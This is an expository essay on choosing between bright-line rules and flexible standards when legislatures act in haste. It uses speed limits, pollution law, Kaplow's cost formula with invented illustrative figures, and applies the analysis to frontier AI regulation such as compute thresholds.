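# Bright-Line Rules and Flexible Standards in Hurried Lawmaking

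## What rules and standards are, and why haste makes the choice harder

Lawmakers can write a command as a rule or a standard. They fix the content of a rule, also called a bright-line rule, before anyone acts, so that officials only have to find the facts afterwards. An example is a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, officials and courts largely supply the content after people have acted. Most fields of law contain both, in different proportions. Tax law consists mainly of rules, while antitrust law relies on standards (Clermont, 2020, *Rules, Standards, and Such*).

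Choosing between rules and standards is harder when a crisis forces a legislature to act quickly, with less inquiry and debate than usual. It is harder still when the subject of the law changes from month to month, as advanced artificial intelligence does.

The definition of the two forms by timing follows *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992). That economic analysis starts from the observation that rules usually cost more to create and standards cost more to interpret and apply. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) describes a rule as one or more triggering facts that lead to a determinate legal result. Under a 65 mph limit, the triggering fact is a speed above 65, and nothing else about the trip matters.

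### A careful fast driver and a careless slow one

That indifference to everything else makes a rule useful, but it also causes the rule's failures. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer describes an experienced driver with a spotless record who takes a well-kept car out on a clear, dry Sunday morning with no traffic and does 70 in a 55 zone. She is driving safely, but she gets a ticket anyway, and telling the officer that the limit exists only for safety doesn't help her. A careless driver on the same road in heavy rain, doing 52 in a car that starts to shake at 50, would endanger everyone near him without breaking the speed limit.

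The limit is over-inclusive for the first driver, because it covers conduct that the law's purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive for the second, because it misses conduct that the purpose does give reason to cover. A standard could in principle get both drivers right, since an officer or judge would look at the actual driving, but in practice different people judge the same driving differently. Montana dropped its fixed limits in the 1990s and required only that driving be "reasonable and prudent". *Thinking Like a Lawyer* recounts that drivers, police officers and judges had widely different ideas of what that meant, so enforcement varied, and in 1998 the state's supreme court struck the provision down as too vague.

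In an earlier article, *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), Schauer argues that every rule is a generalization that lawmakers adopt knowing it will sometimes give the wrong result, so the careful driver's ticket is not a drafting error. Lawmakers who set the driving age at 16 know that some 15-year-olds would drive responsibly and some 30-year-olds do not. The generalization is a rule only if officials follow it even when it gives the wrong result. An officer who waves through every safe driver at 70 and stops every unsafe one at 52 is treating the 55 limit as a rule of thumb, and has in effect gone back to the standard. DeCew, reviewing Schauer's book on the subject, reports that on this view over- and under-inclusive rules are not defective, and counterexamples only raise the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

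The two errors are not equally easy to repair. Suppose a restaurant has a sign reading "No dogs allowed". If the manager lets in a well-behaved guide dog, this narrows the rule slightly, and few people would object. Using the same sign to turn away a customer with a pig stretches the rule to cover something its author never mentioned. Schauer suggests that officials generally seem to claim more power when they broaden a rule than when they decline to apply it, but he warns that this impression depends on a particular view of which mistakes by officials are worse. If he is right, sensible enforcement may partly correct a rule that a hurried legislature has drawn too broadly, while a rule drawn too narrowly will probably require new legislation.

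### Training compute as a proxy

Traffic law uses speed as a stand-in for danger because an officer can measure speed. Lawyers call this a proxy, a measurable feature that a law uses in place of the thing lawmakers want to control. Proxies are common. American securities law makes a company's officers, directors and large shareholders give up any profit from buying and selling its shares within six months. *Thinking Like a Lawyer* points out that this holds even for an insider who had no inside information. Many jurisdictions also ban possessing burglar's tools in order to prevent burglary.

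In AI law, legislators have used training compute as the proxy. Developers train a large AI model by running arithmetic operations that adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the training data. Each operation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number is the model's training compute. A common estimate for language models multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data, and then by six. For 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day (laws define the class differently), and developers have tended to use a great deal of compute to train them. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer.

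A compute threshold appeals to legislators because nobody can test a model that does not yet exist, but a developer can estimate its compute before training starts and has to track it anyway because compute costs money. A high threshold also leaves universities and small firms alone without any need to list them. But compute, like speed, is not the same thing as danger. The threshold could cover a model that took a huge amount of compute to train but has a narrow, harmless use, and miss a much smaller model that someone has tuned to break into computer networks.

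### Most laws mix the two

Most real legislation does not divide as cleanly as 55 mph and "excessive speed." California's traffic law has rules, standards, and something in between. The California Code forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" given the weather, visibility, traffic, and the surface and width of the road, which is a standard much like Montana's. California also sets numerical limits. *Jurisdiction: California*, a digest of the state's speed statutes, lists a general maximum of 65 mph, a maximum of 55 on undivided two-lane highways, and lower "prima facie" limits, including 15 in alleys and 25 in business or residence districts.

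Those lower limits are presumptive rules, which apply unless someone shows good reason for an exception. Under section 22351 of the California Vehicle Code, the presumption runs in both directions. A driver who does 32 in a 25 mph district has broken the law unless she proves that her speed was safe at that time and place and in those conditions. A driver who does 22 on the same street has obeyed the law unless somebody clearly proves that even 22 was unreasonable. The careful driver in the earlier example can therefore still be cleared and the careless one convicted, but who has to prove the case depends on whether the driver exceeded the limit.

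Court procedure also mixes rules and standards. Clermont finds provisions all along the range between them in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the code for civil cases in American federal courts. One disallows requests for evidence that are "unreasonably cumulative". Another lets anyone who is at least 18 and not a party to the case serve legal papers. The drafters evidently thought a fixed number should settle some questions, while a judge should decide others case by case.

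### When, how detailed, and who

Arguments about "flexible" law often confuse when the law gets its content with how detailed it is. Rules get their content before people act, and standards get it afterward. Kaplow insists on keeping timing and detail separate, and speed limits show why. A legislature could replace "55" with a long table of limits by road type, vehicle weight, rainfall and hour of the day. The table would be far more detailed and would fit many more cases, but it would still be a rule because a driver could look up the limit before setting out. California's list of weather, visibility, traffic and road surface also adds detail, but it remains a standard because a driver can't look up a speed in it.

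Schauer regards rules largely as devices for allocating power, and he compares two instructions to the same police officer. If she is told to ticket all drivers who exceed 55 mph and no others, she decides only how fast a car was going. If she is told to "ensure safe driving", she also decides what speed is unlawful and who deserves to be excused. The second instruction gives her more power and also leaves the limit unsettled until after people have driven, but the two don't always go together. Suppose a legislature in an energy crisis orders a transport agency to set suitable limits, and a month later the agency posts 55 on every highway. Drivers face a rule fixed before they act, even though the legislature left the decision to the agency. Power can also shift without any change in the text. *Thinking Like a Lawyer* observes that police typically leave drivers alone until they are at least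 10 mph over the limit, so many people read a 55 sign as permission to do 64.

Not every scholar accepts timing as the dividing line. Clermont finds no agreement on which dimension separates rules from standards or where on it the line falls. He prefers to define a rule as a checklist of yes-or-no conditions and a standard as a judgment on a scale or across several factors. For most purposes the two definitions sort laws the same way. The timing definition is more useful for studying haste because a deadline applies only to what lawmakers settle in advance.

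### What a deadline takes away

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom Clermont quotes, named "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim" as two handicaps of anyone who writes law for future cases. Lawmakers ordinarily reduce their ignorance by holding inquiries and consulting people who know the trade, and they clarify their aims by arguing with one another until they find out what they want. A deadline leaves less time for both the inquiries and the arguments.

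One example is the national 55 mph limit in the United States, which Congress adopted in 1974 in response to an oil shortage. Reason's *Deep-Six 55* (1985) gives an account of its origin by a man who was a special assistant in the Department of Transportation at the time. Officials quickly studied how much fuel the country would save at 40, 50, 55 and 60 mph, and found that savings rose as speeds fell. The department then chose the middle of the range, proposing 50 for cars and 55 for trucks. The former assistant wanted the limit abolished, so he is not a neutral witness, but the difficulty he describes is real. If every reduction in speed saves more fuel, fuel savings alone cannot determine where to set the limit. Choosing a limit also requires deciding how much travel time a gallon is worth, which is a question of aims.

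The same limit also applied to very different roads. *Benefits and costs of the 55 mph speed limit*, a later study, estimated that saving a life through the limit cost much more on rural interstates than on the other affected roads. According to the study, the national limit lasted until 1987.

Haste also leaves less time to test the wording. A federal statute once required people to file certain land claims "prior to December 31" of each year, though Congress almost certainly meant to include the 31st. The Bureau of Land Management rejected a claim filed on that day, and in 1985 six justices of the Supreme Court upheld the rejection. *Thinking Like a Lawyer* uses the case to show how much the literal text of a rule counts. That statute was not written in an emergency, and a drafter working overnight is even less likely to catch such a mistake, which under a rule binds people. More time would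 not prevent every problem, however. Schauer notes that even a rule that seems to fit perfectly can produce the wrong result in a situation nobody could have imagined when it was written.

Haste does less harm when legislators draft a standard than when they draft a rule. They can agree on "reasonable care" in an afternoon and leave an official to work out what it requires later, when the facts of the case are known. The drawback is that people have to act in the meantime without knowing what the official will decide.

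This seems at odds with the common argument that bright lines suit a crisis because they are easy to draft, explain and enforce. Kaplow and Clermont both describe rules as generally more expensive to create than standards. The two sides probably mean different things by drafting. Lawmakers can write down a number in seconds, but finding one that fits takes an inquiry for which they have no time. Whether a hurried number is good enough depends on how far off it is, which is an empirical question. The claims about explanation and enforcement are also empirical. They assume that people who know exactly where the line is will mostly stay behind it, but Clermont observes that knowing a law's exact content helps people evade it as well as obey it.

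Critics commonly object that bright-line rules will be wrong in many cases and soon out of date. The example of the two drivers shows that a rule must sometimes be wrong, but not how often, or whether officials applying a standard would have made fewer mistakes. On the second objection, Clermont lists among the usual advantages of standards that they need less amendment as circumstances change. A fixed number becomes outdated only if nobody revises it, so how much this second objection matters depends on how quickly the technology changes and whether lawmakers revisit the number after the crisis.

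## Kaplow's analysis of what rules and standards cost

Kaplow, who teaches law and economics at Harvard, compares rules and standards by their total cost to society. His 1992 article follows a law through three stages. Lawmakers first work out its content and enact it. People then decide how to act, either on their own understanding of the law or after paying for advice. Later an adjudicator (a court or agency) applies the law to some of their actions. Choosing a rule or a standard to lower costs at one stage usually raises them at another.

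*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) uses a ban on poisoning the water supply as an example. A rule might list the forbidden substances, while a standard might simply forbid releasing "hazardous substances". To write the list, the government has to pay for toxicology before anyone releases anything. A factory manager can then look up her chemical, and a court only has to establish what the factory released. Lawmakers can write the standard with almost no toxicology, but the manager then has to predict what a court will consider hazardous, which may take a chemist as well as a lawyer, and a judge may have to hear the scientific evidence afterwards. The scientific work is still done, but later and perhaps many times.

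Kaplow credits parts of this analysis to two earlier works. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, treated the precision of a law as something lawmakers should choose by weighing costs. The law professor Colin Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), loosely adapted their scheme into four headings: how many people comply, how far the law is over- or under-inclusive, what it costs to make, and what it costs to apply. Kaplow's main additions were to separate when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, and to ask whether people will bother to learn what it requires.

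### Whether people find out what the law requires

Some people find out what the law requires whether it is a rule or a standard. A large chemical company, for example, will pay lawyers to read a list of hazardous substances under a rule, or to predict what a court would call hazardous under a standard. If the lawyers predict well, the company behaves in much the same way under both. The standard saves money only at the drafting stage. After that it costs more each time it is applied, because predicting a court's decision takes more work than reading a list, and a trial about whether a substance is toxic takes more work than a trial about which substance was in the pipe.

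Other people do not find out what the law requires under either a rule or a standard. Someone pouring old paint thinner down a kitchen drain will not consult a list of substances or hire a chemist. He acts on his own guess about what is harmful, so the form of the law does not change his conduct. The rule and the standard then differ only in what they cost to draft and adjudicate. If cases like his rarely reach an adjudicator, drawing up a detailed list for them wastes money.

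Rules have the greatest advantage when people would learn a rule but not a standard. The owner of a small garage might check a printed list but would never commission a toxicology report. The rule can raise total spending on advice, since the owner pays something to consult the list and would pay nothing under the standard. But he checks the list only if he expects the answer to be worth the trouble, and once he has checked it, he is more likely to do what the lawmakers wanted. Kaplow therefore argues that people's conduct is more likely to reflect the content of a rule than that of a standard when the rule is cheaper to apply to their plans.

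Kaplow finds that garage owners buy the amount of advice that is best for society in the simplest setting, where people pay for all the harm they cause and adjudicators make no predictable errors. In other settings they may buy too much or too little. They may buy too much, for instance, if what they learn mainly helps them get around the penalty. A real population will also contain all three kinds of people, so whether a rule or a standard is better depends partly on how many there are of each kind and how much harm each can do.

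### Common and rare chemicals

How often a law applies matters so much because lawmakers have to work out a rule's content only once, however many people use it. If thousands of businesses discharge the same solvent, they can all learn from one government study whether it is dangerous. Under a standard, each business has to investigate or guess, and the parties to each dispute can reopen the question. But for a compound that one laboratory might release once in ten years, a study in advance could easily cost more than it saves, and lawmakers would do better to wait and let an adjudicator examine the compound if anyone releases it.

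The relevant count is of all the acts a law governs, the great majority of which never lead to a case. A court may apply a pollution law twice a year while thousands of managers consult it every week. The acts must also raise the same question. One answer can cover a thousand discharges of the same solvent, but a thousand different compounds may each need a separate study. In that respect, a law covering those compounds is closer to the law for the rare chemical.

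A standard can also become something like a rule without any change in its text. If a court investigates the solvent thoroughly and later courts follow its decision, the next business can look up the answer. Kaplow gives the example of a law banning "hazardous" releases when everyone expects adjudicators to rely on a recent government study. The law would then work almost as if the legislature had enacted the study's findings, and he classes it as rule-like because people can learn its content before they act.

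### The costs as a sum

A short formula brings the stages together:

C = P + n(a + E) + me

C is the total cost of the law, and P is the cost of promulgating it, which covers working out its content and enacting it. The law governs n acts, each with an advice cost a and an error cost E. E is the average loss when people do things the law's purpose gives reason to forbid, or give up things it gives no reason to forbid. Adjudicators decide m cases at a cost of e each. Together, the advice costs (a) and adjudication costs (e) make up the cost of applying the law.

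The following figures are invented, and assume that one act in ten leads to a case, so that m = n/10.

| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Promulgation (P) | 100 | 20 |
| Advice per act (a) | 1 | 4 |
| Error per act (E) | 3 | 2 |
| Each adjudication (e) | 2 | 10 |
| Cost per act after promulgation | 4.2 | 7 |
| Total for 10 acts | 142 | 90 |
| Total for 29 acts | 221.8 | 223 |
| Total for 1,000 acts | 4,300 | 7,020 |

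The rule costs 80 more to make but saves 2.8 on every act, so it is cheaper overall from the 29th act on (80 / 2.8 ≈ 28.6). The rule fits its purpose less well, with an error cost of 3 against 2, but cheaper advice and adjudication more than make up the difference. If only one act in a hundred led to a case, the cost per act would be 4.02 under the rule and 6.1 under the standard, and the rule would need 39 acts to catch up. Most of the rule's advantage in this example comes from cheaper advice rather than cheaper adjudication.

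Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper also depends on what people know. Suppose anyone who acts without advice causes an average error cost of 7 under either form. Under the standard, advice costing 4 cuts this to 2, so people who bear the cost of their errors will buy it. If the price of advice rises to 6, they will guess instead, and the standard will cost 8 per act. If they still take advice under the rule, the rule is cheaper from 22 acts on. If they take no advice under either form, the rule costs 7.2 per act and the standard 8, so the rule is cheaper only if it governs more than 100 acts.

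Measuring such quantities for a real law would be hard. Diver suggested asking a sample of the people affected to apply the law to hypothetical cases. The share of answers matching what the lawmaker wanted would show how well the wording served its purpose, and the time or money people spent answering would show how hard it was to use. He described even these measures as "only expensive proxies". The formula is more useful for working out which facts would change the choice than for producing a reliable total.

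### Why a well-made rule is expensive to draft

The 100 in the example is the cost of a rule whose drafters have worked out where the line should go. Diver divides that work into finding out what effects a rule would have and getting the participants to agree on it. Greater precision usually raises the cost of both. Drafters who commit to an objective line run a greater risk of putting it in the wrong place, and they also expose disagreements about values. Two legislators who want very different things can both vote to ban "unreasonable risk", but they will find it harder to agree on a number.

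Agreement becomes harder to reach as more people have to agree and their views are further apart. Diver therefore expected legislatures and multi-member agencies to prefer open-ended wording, especially when fewer people would take part in working out its meaning later. However, a precise text leaves fewer questions for later amendments or decisions, so some of the initial work replaces work that would otherwise be done later.

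A legislature bears the promulgation cost, while other people bear the costs of advice and error and much of the cost of disputes. In the invented example, choosing the standard saves the lawmakers 80 but costs everyone else 2,800 more over 1,000 acts. A vague law may therefore be a sensible use of limited legislative time or a way of passing the expense on, and readers cannot tell which from its wording alone. Lawmakers under a deadline can also reduce P by choosing a number without much inquiry, but this is likely to raise E and offset some of the saving.

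### Detail is a separate choice

Kaplow separates timing from detail, and this affects which laws can fairly be compared. Diver imagined a policymaker deciding when commercial pilots must stop flying, and wrote three versions of the law. The first banned pilots from flying after their sixtieth birthday, much as American aviation regulations did at the time. The second banned anyone who posed "an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third contained tables of disqualifying combinations of age, experience, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

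Diver judged wording by three qualities. A transparent law uses words with a clear and shared meaning. An accessible law is easy to apply to a real situation. A congruent law produces the results its makers wanted. The age limit is very transparent, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying. The tables might separate safe pilots from dangerous ones accurately, but they are hard to use. "Unreasonable risk" is short and seems faithful to the purpose, but people will interpret it very differently.

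Softening the age limit with exceptions raises the same difficulties. An exception for "reasonably healthy" pilots would be vague. Diver's mock alternative, an exception for anyone who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, would be clear but have little to do with flying.

The age limit differs from the unreasonable-risk test in two ways. Officials settle its content in advance, and they look at only one fact to apply it. Comparing each with a ban on flying when "too old" isolates one difference at a time.

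| | Content settled before people act | Content settled afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | No flying after a sixtieth birthday | No flying when "too old" |
| Many factors | Tables of age, health and experience | No flying if the pilot's full record shows an unreasonable risk |

An adjudicator applying the "too old" test would have to choose an age after the flight, and would still ground fit pilots and miss unfit younger ones. That standard is as crude as the age limit and harder to plan around. A fair comparison is between a rule and a standard in the same row. A critic who compares the age limit with a full review of each pilot's record is objecting to the limit's lack of detail, and lawmakers could fix that by enacting the tables.

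Kaplow argues that standards are naturally subtle only if adjudicators devote almost unlimited resources to every case, which real ones do not. Nobody commissions multiple expert studies for an ordinary negligence dispute over a modest sum. Tax codes and many safety regulations draw far more distinctions than a jury would if it were simply asked what tax or what precautions were appropriate. Diver points out that a vaguely worded standard that looks faithful to its purpose may be over- or under-inclusive in practice because officials misapply it. More precise wording may replace their mistakes with the drafter's.

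Making a rule more detailed also raises some costs. Suppose lawmakers refine the rule in the invented example so that its error cost falls from 3 to 2, the same as the standard's. The extra work raises the cost of promulgation to 150, advice to 1.5 per act and each adjudication to 3. Beyond promulgation, the refined rule costs 3.8 per act. It is cheaper than the standard if the law governs 41 or more acts, but cheaper than the crude rule only if it governs more than 125. Lawmakers should therefore choose the crude rule for a law governing 60 acts.

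Complaints about complicated rules need care for the same reason. Kaplow describes a detailed scheme governing the routes on which drivers may carry hazardous materials. Most drivers never carry them and will ignore the scheme. The few who carry them regularly will study it, and their compliance costs may be high, but they are the people whose choice of route matters. Neither heavy spending on compliance nor widespread ignorance of the details proves that a law is too complex. Low spending may even be a bad sign if it means that hardly anyone has found the distinctions worth learning.

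### Counting acts in frontier AI

Frontier AI has few developers, but it is not necessarily like the rare chemical, because n counts acts, and one company can train, modify and release many models in a year. The number of acts a law governs depends on what triggers the duty. Suppose that five developers each make eight releases a year, counting major updates. A duty to publish an annual safety plan covers five acts a year. On the earlier invented figures, a rule would not become cheaper than a standard until the sixth year, by which time changes in the technology may have made the rule obsolete. A duty to test every release covers 40 acts a year, and the rule would become cheaper within the first year. If the law also covered businesses that adapt other companies' models, the number of acts could reach the thousands.

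Frequent repetition is a weaker argument for a rule, however, when the same few companies repeat the conduct than when thousands of strangers do. A developer that has taken advice on what a regulator means by "reasonable testing" can reuse much of it for its next release, and the regulator can talk to every company it supervises. Both would reduce the cost of advice under a standard over time. The size of the reduction depends on how similar the releases are. Advice about a chatbot may apply to the next chatbot but be of little use for a model that runs laboratory equipment.

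Diver's framework supports both rules and standards here. He found the pressure for bright lines strongest where an agency has many scattered officials deciding a large volume of disputes, as in workplace safety and tax. A small office supervising a few AI companies would face little of that pressure. But he expected clear rules for offenses that are easy to conceal, such as unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals. Violations during a training run could fit that description, since outsiders cannot readily see what happens in one. He also noticed that lawmakers tend to write vaguer tests for licenses than for prohibitions, since a licensing official has to predict future conduct and weigh many considerations. A standard might therefore suit a law requiring permission before each release better than a law banning particular conduct, even if both addressed the same risk.

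AI developers know far more about their models than any regulator does. Kaplow observes that fine legal distinctions can be expensive when the people regulated know the relevant facts and the state has to discover them, because the state may pay for an inquiry in every case while few people change what they do. Having companies report on themselves tends to be efficient in that situation. But detailed reporting duties can lead a company to gather information only to decide how to report its conduct, without changing that conduct. This favors asking AI developers for facts they already need for their own work, such as how much compute they have used.

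The size of the possible errors may matter more than any of this. In the invented example, all the costs are of similar size. If each error cost were a hundred times larger, at 300 for the rule and 200 for the standard, the costs per act would be 301.2 and 205, and no number of acts would make the rule cheaper. If the error costs were reversed, perhaps because developers obey a clear line and exploit a vague one, the rule would be cheaper from the first act. Frequency decides the matter only when the two forms produce errors of roughly similar cost. People who expect AI accidents to be catastrophic should therefore care less about legal fees and more about which form would prevent more accidents, which the formula cannot determine.

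### When only the companies know their costs

Kaplow's analysis assumes that lawmakers can get the information they need if they are willing to pay for it. But a company may be the only one that knows what a precaution would cost it, and it has reason to exaggerate that cost to a regulator. In *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) built a model to find out what difference this makes. They had in mind financial regulation, where holding more capital costs some banks more than others.

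In the model a regulator has to impose one level of precaution, high or low, on all firms alike. In their main numerical example, a firm that takes the high level produces a public benefit of 0.5. Doing so costs a low-cost firm 0.1 and a high-cost firm 1. The regulator would like only the low-cost firms to take the precaution, but cannot tell which they are. Under a rule it has to rely on its estimate of their share, p. The high level is worth requiring only if that estimate is at least

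p* = (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.56

If every share between zero and one is equally likely, the best estimate is a half. The regulator therefore requires only the low level, and the rule produces no gain.

Under a standard, the firms move first. A low-cost firm infers from its own costs that many others probably have low costs too, so it expects a strict requirement and takes the precaution. A high-cost firm expects a lax requirement and waits. The regulator counts how many firms have acted, then sets a strict requirement if the share is above 55 percent and a lax one otherwise. Firms that guessed wrong pay 0.05 to adjust, either by adding the precaution late or by dropping it. After these payments, the average gain is 0.076 per firm, compared with zero under the rule. When Kotowski and colleagues made middling shares of low-cost firms more likely and extreme shares less likely, the gain fell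 to 0.046, because a regulator that knows more at the outset benefits less from watching what firms do.

This advantage depends on low adjustment costs and many small firms. With many firms, if adjusting costs more than a low-cost firm would spend on the precaution, all firms make the same initial choice, so the regulator learns nothing from it. The best rule then does at least as well as the standard.

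A single large firm creates a different problem, because it knows that the regulator will draw conclusions from its behavior. If it took the precaution only when its costs were low, the regulator would treat inaction as proof of high costs and respond leniently, so a low-cost firm would do better by holding back too. In the basic model, the firm's first move therefore never reveals its costs. When adjustment is very expensive, the firm can start with the low level of precaution and count on the regulator to accept it, since ordering a change later would do more harm than good. A rule avoids this because the regulator commits to it before the firm acts.

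Large firms do not always strengthen the case for rules, though. When adjustment costs are intermediate, in one outcome of the model a single firm starts with a high level of precaution because it expects the regulator to order it to catch up otherwise. The regulator then sets a lax requirement, and only a high-cost firm finds it worthwhile to cut back, so the precaution ends up where it does more good than harm. With many firms at the same adjustment costs, a rule is often better than a standard.

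Frontier AI lies somewhere between these extremes, because it has several large developers and each can influence what a regulator comes to regard as normal practice. The cost of adjusting depends on the precaution. A company can probably add monitoring to an online service after release at a moderate cost. Removing a dangerous ability from a finished model may mean repeating part of its training, and a company that has released a model's parameters for public download cannot recall the copies. These differences suggest fixing requirements in advance for steps that are hard to reverse and leaving more room for later judgment about safeguards that developers can change.

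The private-information model alters Kaplow's comparison without replacing it. It leaves out the cost of gathering public information, which is central to his analysis, and assumes perfect enforcement. In the formula's terms, when costs are hidden, a larger promulgation budget may not reduce a rule's error cost, while a standard may reduce its own but require costly adjustments afterwards. In the earlier invented example, the standard would need to gain more than 2.8 per act, net of those adjustment costs, to be cheaper over a long series of acts. Kotowski and colleagues also assume that the regulator knows how much the precaution benefits the public, and they acknowledge that this is a formidable requirement even for bank capital. An AI regulator would often have to estimate the benefit of preventing a kind of accident that has not yet happened, and it could learn little about that benefit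 from what developers spend on precautions.

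## How a deadline and changing technology alter the calculation

In the invented example, the well-made rule was cheaper than the standard from the 29th act on. Those figures apply when the legislature is in no hurry and the subject doesn't change. The table below adds a deadline, a standard that nobody has yet interpreted, and a technology that the rule fits less well as it changes.

| | Promulgation (P) | Error per act (E) | Cost per act after promulgation |
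|---|---|---|---|
| Well-made rule | 100 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Standard whose content people can predict | 20 | 2 | 7 |
| Rule drafted under a deadline | 30 | 8 | 9.2 |
| Standard that nobody has given content | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Well-made rule in its second year | – | 5 | 6.2 |
| Well-made rule in its third year | – | 7 | 8.2 |

### A number chosen in a hurry

Suppose the legislature has only two weeks. It spends 30 on drafting instead of 100, learns less, and puts the line further from where it should be, so the error cost rises from 3 to 8. The standard is now cheaper from the first act, and its advantage grows by 2.2 with each further act. Frequent activity favored the rule when the drafters had more time, but now it favors the standard, because each act repeats the drafters' mistake.

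This result depends heavily on the error cost of 8. Advice and adjudication under the rule cost only 1.2 per act, so over a long series of acts the rule is cheaper than the standard whenever its error cost is below 5.8. If haste raised the error cost only to 5, the hurried rule would become cheaper than the standard at the 13th act, sooner than the well-made rule did, because it cost so little to draft. A deadline therefore has to roughly double the rule's errors before the standard is cheaper in the long run. A legislature in a hurry can't easily tell whether its error cost is 5 or 8.

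Eric Posner's main worry in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, a 1997 talk, is where such numbers would come from (he is not the Posner who wrote with Ehrlich). He restates Kaplow's analysis for a legislature that knows only the probability that an activity is harmful. In the simplest case, where nobody looks up the law, the legislature should draft a rule only if that costs less than enforcing a standard in court after every expected accident.

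Once people take legal advice, the legislature needs far more information. It must estimate the price of advice, what each person would gain from it, and how much the resulting precautions would reduce accidents. Posner argues that gathering all this defeats the purpose. If hearings and studies are thorough enough to supply every number, the legislature will have learned what the law should require and might as well enact a rule. If they are narrower, the legislature must first decide whether they are worth holding, which is another question about costs, and so on without end.

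His argument doesn't seem to apply to some of the numbers. Lawmakers can find out that thousands of businesses discharge solvents without learning which solvents are poisonous, and counting businesses is much cheaper than testing solvents. But the argument does apply to the error cost of a hurried rule, which is the deciding number in the example, because nobody can say how far off a line is without some idea of where it should be.

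Posner thinks legislatures mostly imitate earlier statutes instead of calculating. Imitation can still spread good laws if legislatures revise the ones that visibly fail, though he expects delays. A deadline probably makes copying more tempting, and a new technology leaves fewer earlier statutes worth copying. He also suggests that legislators who want to look hardworking may favor rules, which take visible effort to write, but leave controversial subjects to standards so that courts take the blame. He calls all these points speculative.

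### A standard that nobody has interpreted

The comparison so far has favored the standard, because its cost of 7 assumes that people can predict what an official or court will require. On the day after a legislature demands "reasonable care" with a new technology, there may be no decisions, guidance or trade customs on which to base a prediction. If the error cost is 10 until someone settles what the standard requires, each act under it costs 15, and even the hurried rule is cheaper from the second act. People might sensibly stop paying for legal advice, since lawyers could not predict the requirements either. That would reduce the standard's cost to 11 per act, but the hurried rule would still be cheaper from the sixth act.

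The choice depends on how long it takes for someone to specify what the standard requires. In the earlier example, five AI developers each make eight releases a year, or 200 in total over five years. The hurried rule costs 1,870 in total. The standard costs 1,420, plus 8 for every release made before its requirements are specified, so it costs less if that happens within the first 56 releases, or about 17 months. The standard is therefore the better choice if a regulator publishes sound guidance in three months, but the hurried rule is better if everyone has to wait two years for an appeal court's decision.

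People can err under an empty standard by being too cautious as well as by being careless. Posner borrows an example from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. When Western-made motorcycle helmets began to appear in the Soviet Union, the government mocked them as imperialist but passed no law against them, and by the early 1960s riders were wearing them only at night. Posner expects a much milder version of this wherever officials announce a vague duty and judge people afterwards. People do what they imagine a court would want, and so they "overcomply with standards", whereas under a rule they may follow the letter and defeat the purpose.

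He concludes that a standard can be the wrong choice even for rare conduct that seldom leads to a case, where the cost analysis usually favors a standard. An AI company told to take "reasonable care" might shelve a useful product or write safety paperwork that doesn't improve safety. Both outcomes count toward the error cost, along with the accidents that careless companies cause.

### Whether early harm can be undone

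So far the calculation has counted a mistake in the first month the same as one in the fifth year. That may be badly wrong in a crisis, because legislators often hurry for fear of harm that can't be undone. The next table gives five-year totals for the same 200 acts, assuming the standard acquires its content after exactly one year. Only the weight given to first-year mistakes changes.

| Cost of a first-year mistake | Hurried rule | Standard |
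|---|---|---|
| Same as a later mistake | 1,870 | 1,740 |
| Three times as much | 2,510 | 2,540 |
| Ten times as much | 4,750 | 5,340 |

Whether people can repair early mistakes changes the answer more easily than any other fact about the crisis. If they can, the legislature should choose the standard and put up with a confused first year. If early mistakes are permanent and therefore do at least three times as much harm, the hurried rule is better, even though its line is in the wrong place.

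Permanent harm does not always favor rules, however. The hurried rule does better in the lower rows only because its first-year error cost is 8 and the empty standard's is 10. If the drafters had drawn the line so badly that it missed most of the dangerous conduct, the rule's error cost might be 12, and the same multiplication would favor the standard.

It also matters whether a law errs by being too strict or too lax. If it wrongly holds back a safe AI model, people lose the benefits until lawmakers lift the restriction, but if it wrongly lets through a dangerous one, there may be no remedy once people have downloaded copies. Lawmakers who fear permanent harm therefore have some reason to draw a hurried rule too broadly and narrow it afterwards. This fits Schauer's impression that officials find it easier to make exceptions to a rule than to stretch it. But broad rules can also do permanent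 damage, since a small company that runs out of money while waiting for permission may never reopen.

The economists Marco Ottaviani and Abraham Wickelgren studied a related choice, between approving an activity before it starts and correcting it later. According to Bocconi University's *When to Step in*, a summary of their paper, the threat of later correction leads companies to choose projects that are better for society but also deters them from some worthwhile ones. Later correction works best when regulators can learn from what happens and reversal is cheap. The summary's main example is Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, which regulators approved and critics later attacked as a way of eliminating a competitor.

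Companies can also make reversal harder on purpose, such as by merging two platforms quickly after a takeover. This strengthens the case for acting first, and the two economists favor control in advance for digital markets. An AI developer could do something similar by building a model into thousands of customers' systems before a regulator decides.

Regulators can control conduct in advance without a bright-line rule. Merger authorities, for example, apply broad tests to deals that have not yet closed. A legislature could likewise require approval for each AI release under an open-ended safety standard. The developer would then learn what the standard required before the release could do harm, but after paying to build the model.

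### Legislating now or waiting

A legislature can also wait. Fagan and Khan's *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules* summarizes a 2004 model by Parisi and colleagues that treats a new law like an investment. In that model, the case for waiting is stronger the more lawmakers are unable to recover the resources used to make the law, the more the situation is becoming clearer, the more the law would gain in value later, and the less good it would do in the short run. In a crisis, lawmakers usually can't recover those resources, but acting now tends to have short-run benefits, since the reason for the hurry is to stop some immediate harm. Whether the situation is becoming clearer varies. Investigators may explain an accident within months, while each new generation of AI models raises questions about abilities that the last one didn't have.

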